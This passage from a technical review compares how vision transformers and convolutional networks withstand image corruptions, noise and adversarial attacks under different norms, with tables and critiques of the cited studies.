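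Bai and colleagues then built a hybrid by feeding the output of a ResNet-18's convolutional layers into a small DeiT. The hybrid had about 21 million parameters, close to DeiT-S and ResNet-50, and all three models used DeiT's training recipe. The hybrid beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and by 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the textures of objects but keeps their shapes. DeiT-S did better than both models. Bai and colleagues don't quote a gain for the hybrid on ImageNet-C.

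The hybrid's lead may come from the choice of training recipe. In the main comparison, ResNet-50 scored 4.5% and 8.2% on these datasets with DeiT's recipe. If the hybrid's lead is relative to those scores, the hybrid scored about 5.6% and 10.7%. ResNet-50 scored 6.3% and 10.8% with its own best recipe, so adding transformer blocks improved the scores no more than switching to a better recipe did.

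Bai and colleagues also tested the models from their 300-epoch runs with DeiT's full recipe:

| Model | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.1% | 50.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 80.2% | 45.8 |
| DeiT-S | 79.9% | 42.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 82.1% | 40.8 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8% | 38.0 |

At similar clean accuracy, DeiT-S led ResNet-101 by 3.0 points and DeiT-B led ResNet-200 by 2.8. But these ResNets were trained with DeiT's recipe, which doesn't suit them. In the 100-epoch tests, ResNet-50 did 3.3 points worse with that recipe than with its best one, a difference about as large as DeiT's leads here. Bai and colleagues don't report a ResNet trained for 300 epochs with its own best recipe, so the true gap between models of equal accuracy might be smaller.

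Naseer and colleagues also found that DeiT-S had a lower mCE than a ResNet-50, even one trained with AugMix, an augmentation method designed for corruptions. However, both ViTs and CNNs were more vulnerable when trained without augmentation.

### When only part of the image is corrupted

Gu and colleagues provide the most direct argument for attention. They took 10,000 images that both models in a matched pair classified correctly, chose some of the 196 input patches at random and corrupted them at the highest severity. These are the fooling rates, averaged over the 15 types of corruption in ImageNet-C:

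| Corrupted input patches | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.7% | 1.8% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| 96 | 18.2% | 7.4% | 31.6% | 14.6% |
| 160 | 43.4% | 22.1% | 56.4% | 35.8% |
| 196 (whole image) | 49.8% | 38.9% | 61.3% | 55.9% |

Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to a ViT's ability to give corrupted patches less attention and rely on the clean ones, while a ResNet treats all regions alike. The numbers fit this explanation. With 160 corrupted patches, DeiT-S led by 21.3 points. With all 196 corrupted, leaving no clean patches to attend to, its lead fell to 10.9 points.

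But their direct evidence for it is example images. Attention rollout maps show DeiT attending less to corrupted patches on the main object, and averaged feature maps show little change in ResNet. They did not measure how much attention shifted across many images, because the gradient maps they had used for adversarial patches were too noisy here.

The patch grid could also explain the result. All the corrupted squares lined up with DeiT's input patches, so its first layer never mixed clean and corrupted pixels. A ResNet's filters slide across the borders between the squares and mix the two from the start. Gu and colleagues got the same ranking with larger squares, but those also followed the grid. Testing MLP-Mixer, which has the same grid but no attention, would help separate the two explanations.

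Ignoring bad patches also can't explain much of the advantage on ImageNet-C, where the corruption usually covers the whole image.

### Large pretrained models

Paul and Chen (2022), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, found a much larger gap between public models. ViT-L/16 had an mCE of 45.5, and a BiT based on a ResNet-101 with three times the usual width had 58.3. The two models are well matched in some respects. Both were trained on ImageNet-21k before ImageNet, their clean accuracies were 85.2% and 84.7%, and the ViT had 305 million parameters to BiT's 388 million.

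The ViT still trained differently from BiT, using the Adam optimiser and dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training) where BiT used SGD without dropout. BiT's different normalisation and its sensitivity to how testers resize and crop images may also have affected its score.

Paul and Chen attribute the ViT's robustness partly to self-attention, but comparing two finished models can't separate the effect of attention from the rest of the design. The ViT also lost its advantage when they reduced the contrast. The lowest mCE they list, 28.3, belongs to Noisy Student, a CNN trained with extra images and heavy augmentation.

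### Redesigning the CNN without attention

Wang and colleagues changed the ResNet in steps to see which features of a ViT besides attention could explain its advantage. They kept DeiT's recipe fixed and computation close to DeiT-S's. Their unchanged ResNet-50 had an mCE of 51.2, and their DeiT-S had 42.8.

The experiments started with four variants of ResNet. Each used depth-wise convolution, which applies a separate filter to each channel and needs much less computation than standard convolution. One variant kept ResNet's narrow blocks. The other three widened the middle of the block and differed in whether the depth-wise convolution came first, in the middle or last. All four came close to DeiT-S in clean accuracy but were clearly less robust.

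Wang and colleagues then made three changes:

- They replaced ResNet's first layer with one that cuts the image into 16×16 patches, as a ViT does.
- They enlarged the depth-wise filters from 3×3 to 11×11, or to 7×7 in the wide block with the filter in the middle, where larger filters made training unstable.
- They kept one activation layer and one normalisation layer per block instead of three of each.

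These are the mCEs:

| Changes | Narrow block | Wide, filter in middle | Wide, filter first | Wide, filter last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 | 49.0 |
| Patches | 44.3 | 42.5 | 43.9 | 43.8 |
| Fewer layers | 49.3 | 47.0 | 45.0 | 46.4 |
| Patches and larger filters | 42.5 | 41.1 | 43.7 | 43.7 |
| Patches and fewer layers | 43.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 40.7 |
| Larger filters and fewer layers | 45.2 | 46.7 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
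| All three | 42.3 | 42.1 | 40.9 | 41.6 |

With all three changes, every variant had a lower mCE than DeiT-S's 42.8, though none used attention. Wang and colleagues trained each variant three times, and the average mCEs ranged from 41.2 to 41.9, with standard deviations of at most 0.6. The lead over DeiT-S is small, and Wang and colleagues had chosen the best position for each remaining layer by testing the alternatives, while DeiT-S got no such tuning. The result therefore shows that CNNs can match DeiT-S, but it is weak evidence that they are better.

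Cutting the image into patches helped most, lowering the mCE by 4.0 to 5.8 points on its own. The effect depended on patch size. With 4×4 patches, three of the four variants did slightly worse than with ResNet's usual 7×7 first filter. With 8×8 patches all four improved, and with 16×16 patches they improved further, although clean accuracy fell by 1.2 to 2.1 points.

The wide filter itself seems to matter for this gain, which doesn't come simply from shrinking the image early. Wang and colleagues also tried a first stage of four 3×3 layers that each halve the width of the map, for the same sixteenfold reduction. This stage gave higher clean accuracy than the 16×16 patches, but its mCEs were between 46.2 and 49.0.

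The larger filters were meant to imitate attention, which can combine information from distant parts of the image. Wang and colleagues call them necessary for robustness, but their results don't support this. Among the four variants that already had patches and fewer layers, larger filters helped two and hurt two. With 3×3 filters, three of the four had already beaten DeiT-S. But the 3×3 filters act on a map only 14 positions wide, so even they can connect distant parts of the image within a few layers.

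The ResNet student's failure in the earlier distillation test showed a limit of that ResNet design, not of CNNs in general. When Wang and colleagues used DeiT-S as the teacher, the redesigned CNNs reached mCEs of 41.0 to 42.4, while the unchanged variants stayed between 47.9 and 50.8. Most scores differed by less than a point from those obtained without a teacher.

Three of the four redesigned networks at DeiT-B's size had mCEs of about 35, and the fourth had 38.8, compared with 37.9 for DeiT-B. These larger CNNs used ConvNeXt's training recipe, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of architecture.

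The redesigned small CNNs did not match DeiT-S on ImageNet-A, where they scored between 11.8% and 14.0% and DeiT-S scored 19.9%. Raising the resolution to 320 pixels narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the objects in these photographs tend to be small. Attention might help with such images, but they are difficult natural photographs, not corrupted ones.

### Was ResNet-50 a fair stand-in for CNNs?

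ResNet-50 was the usual baseline when Bai and colleagues ran their tests, but it dates from 2015, and ConvNeXt appeared soon afterwards. Wang and colleagues compared the newer models:

| Model | Uses attention | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no | 78.4% | 51.2 |
| Swin-T | yes | 81.4% | 48.4 |
| DeiT-S | yes | 79.8% | 42.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | no | 82.1% | 41.6 |

ConvNeXt-T did slightly better than DeiT-S and much better than Swin-T. ConvNeXt-T's higher clean accuracy helps, since mCE includes errors the model would also make without the corruption. But clean accuracy can't explain why Swin-T did worse than DeiT-S. Swin-T starts with 4×4 patches, which also brought little benefit in the redesigned CNNs, but Swin-T also differs from DeiT-S in many other ways.

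ConvNeXt also starts with 4×4 patches, so 16×16 patches aren't necessary either. It does have larger filters and fewer activation and normalisation layers. The redesigned CNN that puts its depth-wise filter first, as ConvNeXt does, reached 42.9 with only those two changes, so a CNN can match DeiT-S in more than one way.

*Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions* (2022) also found large differences among transformers. PVTv1-L, a transformer whose feature maps shrink with depth like a ResNet's, scored 13.96 mCE points worse than another transformer in the same test, a larger gap than the original 9.9 points between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. The presence of attention is therefore a poor predictor of a model's score, and a finding about ResNet-50 and DeiT-S can't be generalized to convolutional networks and transformers as a whole.

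### Wide filters, pooling and random noise

Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, suggest why a wide first filter might help. (A different Kim led the 2022 study of phase attacks.) They added strong Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel value independently, to ImageNet photographs and tested 1,174 pretrained models.

A filter that averages a k×k square also averages the noise in it. If the noise in each pixel has variance σ², the noise left after averaging has variance

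$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k^2}$$

Going from 16×16 to 32×32 patches therefore cuts it to a quarter. Kim and colleagues prove that the same rate holds for a wider class of smooth filters. The first layer of a trained ViT also has filters that respond to fine detail, so the real benefit may be smaller.

Their results from pretrained models are less convincing on patch size than on resolution. They measured robustness by how far a model rose in the ranking once they added noise. By this measure, ViT-B did better with 32×32 patches than with 16×16. But a model that starts near the bottom has more room to rise. These are their results for ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k:

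| Input patch | Clean accuracy | With noise | Accuracy lost | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 85.80% | 73.50% | 12.3 points | 27 |
| 16×16 | 84.53% | 71.19% | 13.3 points | 65 |
| 32×32 | 80.71% | 65.31% | 15.4 points | 327 |

The model with the largest patches rose furthest but lost the most accuracy. But lower resolution often increased absolute accuracy on corrupted images. A ViT-B trained only on ImageNet was 62.2% accurate under noise with 224-pixel images and 60.2% with 384-pixel images, although it was less accurate on clean images at 224 pixels.

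Kim and colleagues provide better evidence for wide filters. They trained ResNet-50s, which have no attention, from scratch on five smaller datasets, including ones of pets, birds and cars, and found that larger filters in the first layer improved accuracy under noise.

A standard ResNet-50 has another weakness that a ViT lacks, an early max-pooling step. This step keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood, which tends to be one that noise has pushed upwards. If nine neighbouring values are equal before noise, averaging them leaves a mean squared error of 0.11σ², while taking the maximum leaves about 2.56σ². When Kim and colleagues switched ResNet-50 to average pooling, accuracy under noise rose from 41.8% to 49.3% on pets and from 27.3% to 43.1% on aircraft, but by only 0.7 points on birds. Part of the gap between ResNet-50 and a ViT under noise could therefore come from max pooling.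 Gaussian noise is only one of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, so the result may not extend to others such as blur or fog.

### An effect of preprocessing

Kim and colleagues also found that two ViTs with nearly the same architecture can respond very differently to noise. CLIP's ViTs, which learn to match images with captions, fell in the ranking under noise, while ViT-Bs trained on labelled images rose.

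Part of the difference comes from how the models rescale pixels. Before an image enters the network, the software subtracts a mean μ from each pixel value and divides the result by a constant s:

$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{s}$$

Many supervised ViTs use s = 0.5 for all three colours, while CLIP uses about 0.27. A pixel change of 0.10 therefore becomes 0.20 in those ViTs and about 0.37 in CLIP. CLIP's constants amplify a change up to 1.91 times as much as the supervised ViTs' constants do.

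Kim and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning CLIP's ViT-B/16 on photographs of pets with different constants. Accuracy under noise was 58.4% with the usual ImageNet constants, 70.2% with CLIP's larger ones, and 77.3% with constants of 0.5. A supervised ViT-B trained on ImageNet scored 89.2% with constants of 0.5, so the constants explain only about a third of the gap between CLIP and the supervised model in this case. They explained most of the gap for another version of CLIP that had more training on labelled images.

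Rescaling alone doesn't have to make a model less robust, because the first layer could learn smaller weights to compensate. The fine-tuning results suggest that pretrained models don't fully compensate. For the two supervised ViTs, changing the constants changed results by at most 2.6 points on any of the five datasets. That is enough to affect a close comparison between a ViT and a CNN that use different constants.

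### ResNets and ViTs with the same pretraining data

CLIP also allows a comparison of ResNets and ViTs that OpenAI trained on the same images and captions. Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, tested them in six settings without further training. For each setting, a language model chose suitable corruptions from a fixed list, such as rain for driving and clouds for satellite images. These are the mCEs relative to CLIP's larger ViT-L/14, which scores 1.00:

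| Setting | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1.25 | 1.27 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Food | 1.52 | 1.48 | 1.51 | 1.25 |
| Manufacturing | 1.05 | 0.83 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| Medical | 1.64 | 1.61 | 1.32 | 1.38 |
| Faces | 1.28 | 1.35 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| Satellite | 1.65 | 1.49 | 1.40 | 1.23 |

ViT-B/16 beat ResNet-50 in every setting, but ResNet-101 was the best of the four in manufacturing. The ViTs' lead comes partly from their higher accuracy on clean images. Koddenbrock and colleagues also report a relative error, which counts only the additional mistakes that corruption causes. By that measure, ViT-B/16 was clearly better than ResNet-50 in three settings, about equal in two and worse on medical images.

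Using the same data removes one major difference, but ViT-B is much larger than ResNet-50. CLIP's ResNets are also not pure CNNs, because their final pooling step uses attention. The comparison is therefore evidence that these ViTs have an advantage, but not that attention caused it.

ViT-L/14 had a lower mCE with 336-pixel images than with 224-pixel images in all six settings, although Koddenbrock and colleagues state elsewhere that higher resolution reduces robustness. Kim and colleagues, however, had found that lower resolution helps against noise, so the best resolution may depend on the type of corruption.

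### Why these results don't carry over to attacks

Two models' robustness ranking can reverse when an attacker chooses the distortion. Gu and colleagues' DeiT-S handled ordinary corruption of its input patches better than their ResNet-50 did, but two optimised patches fooled it on 95.4% of images, compared with 59.3% for ResNet-50. Attention may help a ViT ignore ordinary corruption, but an optimised patch can draw that attention to itself.

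Wide filters have a similar limit. Averaging reduces random noise because the changes to different pixels mostly cancel out, but an attacker can make them add up. Take a ViT filter with 768 weights, all of size a but with different signs. Independent noise with standard deviation σ typically changes its output by

$$a\sigma\sqrt{768}\approx 28\,a\sigma$$

An attacker who changes every pixel value by σ, matching the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, changes the output by 768aσ, about 28 times as much as random noise does. With 32×32 patches, the ratio rises to about 55. A wide filter can therefore make a model much more robust to noise without protecting it from an attacker who knows the weights.

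## After adversarial training, which family resists unseen attacks better?

After training against L∞ attacks, ViTs usually keep more accuracy than CNNs under L2 and L1 attacks, even when the CNN resists L∞ attacks better. In small models, much of this difference comes from the first layer rather than attention. In a large 2025 study of fine-tuning on small datasets, however, a CNN ranked first. Most of the "unseen" attacks in this research are Lp attacks, and the few non-Lp tests show smaller and less consistent differences.

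### What a change of norm tests

On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the ImageNet studies mostly train against L∞ changes of up to 4/255 (four grey levels) and test against L2 changes of up to 2 and L1 changes of up to 75.

The training attack can change an image more in total than the L2 or L1 attack. Changing all 150,528 values of an image by four grey levels gives an L2 length of 6.1 and an L1 length of about 2,360. But the L2 and L1 attacks can concentrate their changes on a few values. An attacker can change four values from minimum to maximum within an L2 limit of 2, or 75 values (25 whole pixels) within an L1 limit of 75. An unrestricted 16×16 patch has 768 values and can exceed both limits many times over, so even good L1 robustness doesn't guarantee robustness to patches.

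### Equal under L∞, far apart elsewhere

Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, tested seven L∞-trained models on 1,000 ImageNet images. Besides the three norms, they used an L0 attack on 100 pixels, a 16×16 adversarial patch, and an adversarial frame two pixels wide around the edge, which covers 3.5% of the image. These are the accuracies of six of the models:

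| Model | Patch | Frame | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ (trained) | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, from Bai and colleagues | 14.5% | 19.7% | 5.7% | 3.1% | 15.6% | 36.7% | 68.2% |
| ResNet-50, retrained | 16.3% | 24.3% | 6.6% | 3.9% | 19.2% | 36.7% | 68.9% |
| DeiT-S, from Bai and colleagues | 21.4% | 25.8% | 24.5% | 21.7% | 40.1% | 35.6% | 66.4% |
| XCiT-S | 18.7% | 21.6% | 20.8% | 22.2% | 45.3% | 41.7% | 72.8% |
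| ResNet-50, modified | 17.1% | 20.8% | 14.5% | 11.2% | 34.3% | 44.0% | 69.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 21.9% | 18.7% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 30.6% | 46.2% | 70.7% |

Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50, which uses GELU, was again about as accurate as DeiT-S under L∞ attacks, but DeiT-S was 24.5 points more accurate under L2 and 18.6 points more accurate under L1. ConvNeXt-T was the most accurate under the L∞ attack but was less accurate than DeiT-S under L2 and L1.

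Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with strong augmentation and ResNet-50 without it, which could explain part of the gap. But XCiT-S, a hybrid with convolutions inside its attention blocks, did better than DeiT-S under L2 attacks after training with only light augmentation, so strong augmentation isn't the only way to get good L2 robustness.

### Patches without attention

The modified ResNet-50 has no attention, but its L2 accuracy is much closer to DeiT-S's. To see which change was responsible, Croce and Hein altered a ResNet-50 step by step towards ConvNeXt. They trained each version for only 16 epochs, so the scores are lower than in the main test:

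| Version | Clean | L∞ (trained) | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| With GELU | 61.8% | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| With wider, depth-wise convolutions | 63.0% | 28.5% | 19.6% |
| With a first layer that cuts the image into patches | 61.4% | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| With patches and GELU | 64.4% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| With all three changes | 64.6% | 35.0% | 38.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 65.2% | 37.9% | 29.5% |
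| ConvNeXt-T without layer scale | 65.2% | 36.5% | 36.7% |

Cutting the image into patches more than doubled L2 accuracy and slightly lowered L∞ accuracy. Croce and Hein suggest that this is because each filter then works on its own small group of pixels. For a change x to d values,

$$\|x\|_\infty\le\|x\|_2\le\sqrt{d}\,\|x\|_\infty$$

The factor √d is 388 for a whole image but about 7 for one 4×4 patch, which has 48 values. The two norms are therefore more alike within a patch, so training against one should help more against the other. The paper offers this as a conjecture and does not test it separately.

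The last two rows show how much a minor component can matter. Layer scale multiplies each block's output by learned numbers. Removing it from ConvNeXt-T raised L2 accuracy by 7.2 points and lowered L∞ accuracy by 1.4 points.

### The convolutional stem

A year later, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) improved robustness to unseen norms by replacing the initial patch layer with a convolutional stem, a short stack of convolutions. In a ViT, the stem has four layers of 3×3 filters, each followed by layer normalisation and GELU. The filters move in steps of two, so each layer halves the width, reducing a 224-pixel-wide image to 14 positions across.

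A ViT with this stem is strictly a hybrid, although its transformer blocks still receive 196 tokens. Each token now depends on a region 31 pixels wide instead of its own 16-pixel square, so neighbouring tokens share part of the image. ConvNeXt starts with 4×4 patches, so its stem needs only two such layers. The stem adds about 8% to the computation of a ViT-S and 3% to that of a ConvNeXt-T.

Singh and colleagues also included an isotropic ConvNeXt, which helps to isolate attention. It has the layout of a ViT, with 16×16 patches and no shrinking between blocks, but uses depth-wise convolution in place of attention. All the models began with weights from ordinary ImageNet training and then had adversarial training with strong augmentation. These are their accuracies under AutoAttack on 5,000 images:

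| Model | Parameters | Epochs | Clean | L∞ (trained) | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 22 million | 300 | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 22 million | 300 | 69.0% | 44.2% | 36.6% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 million | 300 | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ViT-S with stem | 23 million | 300 | 72.6% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with stem | 23 million | 300 | 70.0% | 45.9% | 49.2% | 27.8% |
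| ConvNeXt-T with stem | 29 million | 300 | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-B | 87 million | 50 | 73.3% | 50.0% | 52.1% | 33.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 50 | 75.6% | 54.3% | 48.5% | 23.7% |
| ViT-B with stem | 87 million | 250 | 76.3% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B with stem | 89 million | 250 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |

Among the small models, the stem affects robustness far more than the family does. Changing the stem added 12.9 points of L2 accuracy to ViT-S and 10.4 to ConvNeXt-T, while the two families differed by at most 2 points when they had the same kind of stem. Replacing attention with convolution in a ViT's layout changed accuracy under the unseen L2 and L1 norms by at most about a point. Attention therefore does not explain a small ViT's robustness to these attacks under this training recipe.

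Which family resists unseen attacks better depends on the training recipe. When Singh and colleagues started from random weights and used only light augmentation, ViT-S kept 35.5% accuracy under L2 attacks, compared with 20.8% for the isotropic ConvNeXt.

The large models differ more. With the stem, ViT-B was 7.2 points better than ConvNeXt-B under L2 and 8.7 points better under L1, but 1.5 points worse under the trained attack. The stem had much less effect at this size. After 50 epochs, it raised ViT-B's L2 accuracy by 2.2 points and lowered its L1 accuracy by 1.9 points. Singh and colleagues did not train a large isotropic ConvNeXt, so the large ViT's lead could come from attention or from its layout.

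Adding a patch layer improved ResNet-50, while removing one improved ConvNeXt. The size of the first filters may partly explain this difference, because the patch layer had replaced ResNet's overlapping 7×7 filters. In a two-layer stem for ConvNeXt-T, L2 accuracy was 38.8% with 7×7 first filters, 44.2% with 5×5 and 47.8% with 3×3. But 5×5 and 3×3 filters did about equally well after ordinary pretraining of the whole network, and ViT-S also did well with 7×7 filters. Singh and colleagues leave open why the stem has this effect.

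In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) also found that a convolutional stem beat 4×4 patches in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, by 33.1% to 31.7%. They tested only L∞ attacks, so their result doesn't apply to unseen ones.

### Twenty architectures with one recipe

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, compared more designs under a single recipe. (This Liu worked on neither Swin nor ConvNeXt.) They trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 against L∞ changes of up to eight grey levels, with the same optimiser, augmentation and number of epochs. Their main score is worst-case accuracy over a set of attacks 𝒜:

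$$W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i))=y_i\big]$$

An image counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. If one attack fools a model on half the images and another fools it on the other half, its worst-case accuracy is zero, although it is 50% accurate under each attack. These are some of the results:

| Architecture | Type | Clean | L∞ AutoAttack (trained norm) | L2 | L1 | Worst case |
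|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | transformer | 76.0% | 38.2% | 35.8% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| CoAtNet | hybrid | 77.7% | 39.9% | 33.8% | 42.3% | 32.2% |
| ViT | transformer | 78.8% | 38.0% | 30.9% | 39.3% | 29.2% |
| MLP-Mixer | neither | 62.9% | 31.8% | 29.3% | 36.5% | 27.4% |
| VGG | CNN | 84.3% | 41.7% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 25.3% |
| Swin | transformer | 80.4% | 41.3% | 26.6% | 30.5% | 25.0% |
| ResNet | CNN | 87.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 15.9% | 14.3% |
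| CvT | hybrid | 73.8% | 33.7% | 12.8% | 9.3% | 8.8% |

The ResNet was more accurate than the ViT on clean images and under the attack used in training, but its worst-case accuracy was half the ViT's. Liu and colleagues conclude that transformers often generalise better to unseen attacks, while CNNs tend to overfit the training attack. The same ranking gives reason to doubt that attention is the cause, because MLP-Mixer beat every CNN without using attention, and CvT, which does use it, came last.

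Liu and colleagues' explanation is that attention produces sparse weights, most of them close to zero. It rests on a bound for how easily a model fits random labels, a standard measure of the risk of overfitting. For a linear classifier whose weights have an Lp norm of at most Θ, adversarial training adds a term of up to

$$\varepsilon\,\Theta\,\frac{d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here ε is the attack limit, d the number of input values and n the number of training images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the factor d^{1−1/p} is about 55 for p = 2 but 1 for p = 1. This links sparse weights to a tighter bound, because limiting the L1 norm of the weights encourages sparsity. Liu and colleagues derive a similar bound for a simplified transformer.

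A bound of this kind doesn't show that sparsity causes the difference between real networks, and their experiments support it only weakly. Penalising the L1 norm of a ResNet's weights raised its worst-case accuracy by only about 2 points. They also replaced CoAtNet's attention stages with convolution. CoAtNet scored 30.3% with three attention stages, 26.7% with one and 27.6% with none. Even without attention it beat the ResNet by 13 points, so most of its lead must come from something other than attention.

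Patch size again affected robustness to other norms. Reducing a ViT's patches from 8×8 to 2×2 improved its accuracy under the attack used in training but cut its worst-case accuracy from 30.7% to 23.8%. On ImageNet, the gap between families was smaller, with a ViT at 24.8% and a ResNet at 20.1%.

### A fine-tuning study that ranks a CNN first

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reaches a different result when training data is scarce and training starts from a pretrained model. It covers 40 pretrained backbones (networks without their final classification layer) with 5 to 90 million parameters, including plain ViTs, Swin, ConvNeXt, ResNet-50 and several hybrids.

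The researchers fine-tuned every backbone on six datasets: general objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite images. The training sets have between 1,020 and 6,922 images. They used three protocols:

- updating all weights for 50 epochs
- updating all weights for five epochs
- training only the final layer for 50 epochs

They also compared the loss of classic adversarial training with another, TRADES, which combines the classification loss on the clean image x with a penalty for changing the output on the attacked image x′:

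$$\ell(f(x),y)+\beta\,\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

KL measures how far apart the two sets of output probabilities are. The researchers set β to 1. In both cases, the training attack took ten steps within an L∞ limit of 4/255. Combining 40 backbones, two losses, three protocols and six datasets produced 1,440 fine-tuned models. The researchers measured each model's accuracy on clean images, under L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, and on common corruptions of medium severity, a total of 7,200 measurements.

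To combine these measurements, the main ranking uses the Borda score, a method from elections. Each pair of a dataset and a test acts as a voter v and ranks the 80 combinations of backbone and loss within a protocol. A combination i receives one point from each voter for every combination ranked below it:

$$B(i)=\sum_v\big(m_v-\text{rank}_v(i)\big)$$

where m_v is the lowest rank that voter v gives, normally 80. With 30 voters, the maximum is 30 × 79 = 2,370 points. The sum score simply adds up the 30 accuracies, so its maximum is 30. These are some of the results after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning:

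| Rank | Backbone | Pretraining | Loss | Borda score | Sum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-22k | TRADES | 2,281 | 19.8 |
| 2 | CoAtNet-2 (hybrid) | ImageNet-12k, then 1k | TRADES | 2,127 | 18.7 |
| 5 | ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-22k, then 1k | TRADES | 2,001 | 17.0 |
| 6 | EVA-02-B (transformer) | predicting hidden patches | TRADES | 1,995 | 17.6 |
| 8 | Swin-B | ImageNet-22k, then 1k | TRADES | 1,990 | 18.1 |
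| 11 | ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-22k | classic | 1,922 | 16.0 |
| 13 | Swin-B | ImageNet-22k, then 1k | classic | 1,792 | 16.8 |
| 52 | ViT-B | ImageNet-22k | TRADES | 909 | 9.2 |

ImageNet-22k is another name for ImageNet-21k. The winning ConvNeXt-B had an average rank of about 4 and an average accuracy of 66%. CNNs were also best on each of the six datasets.

The CNNs' lead over transformers is less clear than this suggests. Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B with the same two pretraining stages had almost equal Borda scores under either loss, and Swin-B had the higher sum score under both. The plain ViT-B averaged only 31% accuracy, which may mean its fine-tuning went wrong.

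Shorter or partial fine-tuning also changed the order. Backbones already adversarially trained on ImageNet took the top three places under both protocols. ConvNeXt-T ranked first after five epochs, and DeiT-S ranked first when only the final layer was trainable. But the best sum score after five epochs was only 7.7, so these protocols produced much weaker models.

### Are CNNs less consistent across attacks?

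*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also reports a mean absolute correlation, which was 0.740 for convolutional models, 0.816 for attention models and 0.871 for hybrids after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. For each dataset, the researchers ranked the models in a family separately under each of the five tests. They then computed C, the Spearman correlation between the rankings, for every pair of tests and averaged the absolute values:

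$$\text{MAC}=\frac{1}{5\cdot 4}\sum_{l\neq k}|C_{l,k}|$$

The final figure is the average over the six datasets. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* interprets high values as more uniform robustness, which would make CNNs the least uniformly robust family.

However, the score compares the order of models, not the accuracy of each model across tests. Suppose three models score 60%, 50% and 40% under L∞ and 6%, 5% and 4% under L1. The correlation is 1, although all three almost always fail under L1. A group can also score highly because it contains a few badly tuned models that come last in every test. Because the score uses absolute values, a complete reversal of the order between two tests would also count as perfect consistency.

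The values are therefore more useful for choosing a model than for judging how robust it is. Among hybrids, the model that does best in one test is more likely to do best in another, so testing against each expected attack matters more for CNNs. However, the hybrid figure comes from only 12 combinations of backbone and loss, and on the flower dataset CNNs had a higher value than attention models.

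### Why do the studies disagree?

The three studies address different questions and use different amounts of data. Liu and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on 50,000 tiny images, so the architecture had to make up for the lack of pretraining. Singh and colleagues started from pretrained weights but trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet images. The 2025 study had a few thousand images per task, so its results depend more on what each backbone learned in pretraining.

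The results also depend on the training loss. TRADES improved convolutional and hybrid models more than classic adversarial training did, but made little difference on average for attention models. Singh and colleagues used only classic training. With that loss, Swin-B had the highest sum score in the 2025 study, although ConvNeXt-B had the highest Borda score. But Liu and colleagues found similar patterns with TRADES on CIFAR-10, so the loss alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

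The studies also tuned their models differently. Liu and colleagues used the same settings for all the models in their main comparison, which may suit some better than others. The 2025 study tuned the learning rate, weight decay and schedule separately for each combination and dataset. It limited each search to 140 minutes of computation, so it could try more settings for models that train faster. This is realistic for a user with fixed computing time, but it means the results reflect ease of tuning as well as robustness.

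Finally, the scores measure different things. The five tests in the 2025 ranking are clean accuracy, common corruptions, attacks in the norm used for training, L2 attacks and L1 attacks. Only the last two correspond to the unseen attacks on which Singh and colleagues' large ViTs did best. A CNN could therefore rank first overall even if a ViT resisted L2 and L1 attacks better.

### What happens outside the Lp norms?

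Neither family was clearly better against patch and frame attacks in Croce and Hein's first table, where the ViT advantage was much smaller than under L2 and L1. DeiT-S beat the retrained ResNet-50 by 20.9 points under L2, but by only 5.1 under patches and 1.5 under frames. ConvNeXt-T did slightly better than DeiT-S against patches, by five images out of 1,000, but was 7.1 points worse against frames.

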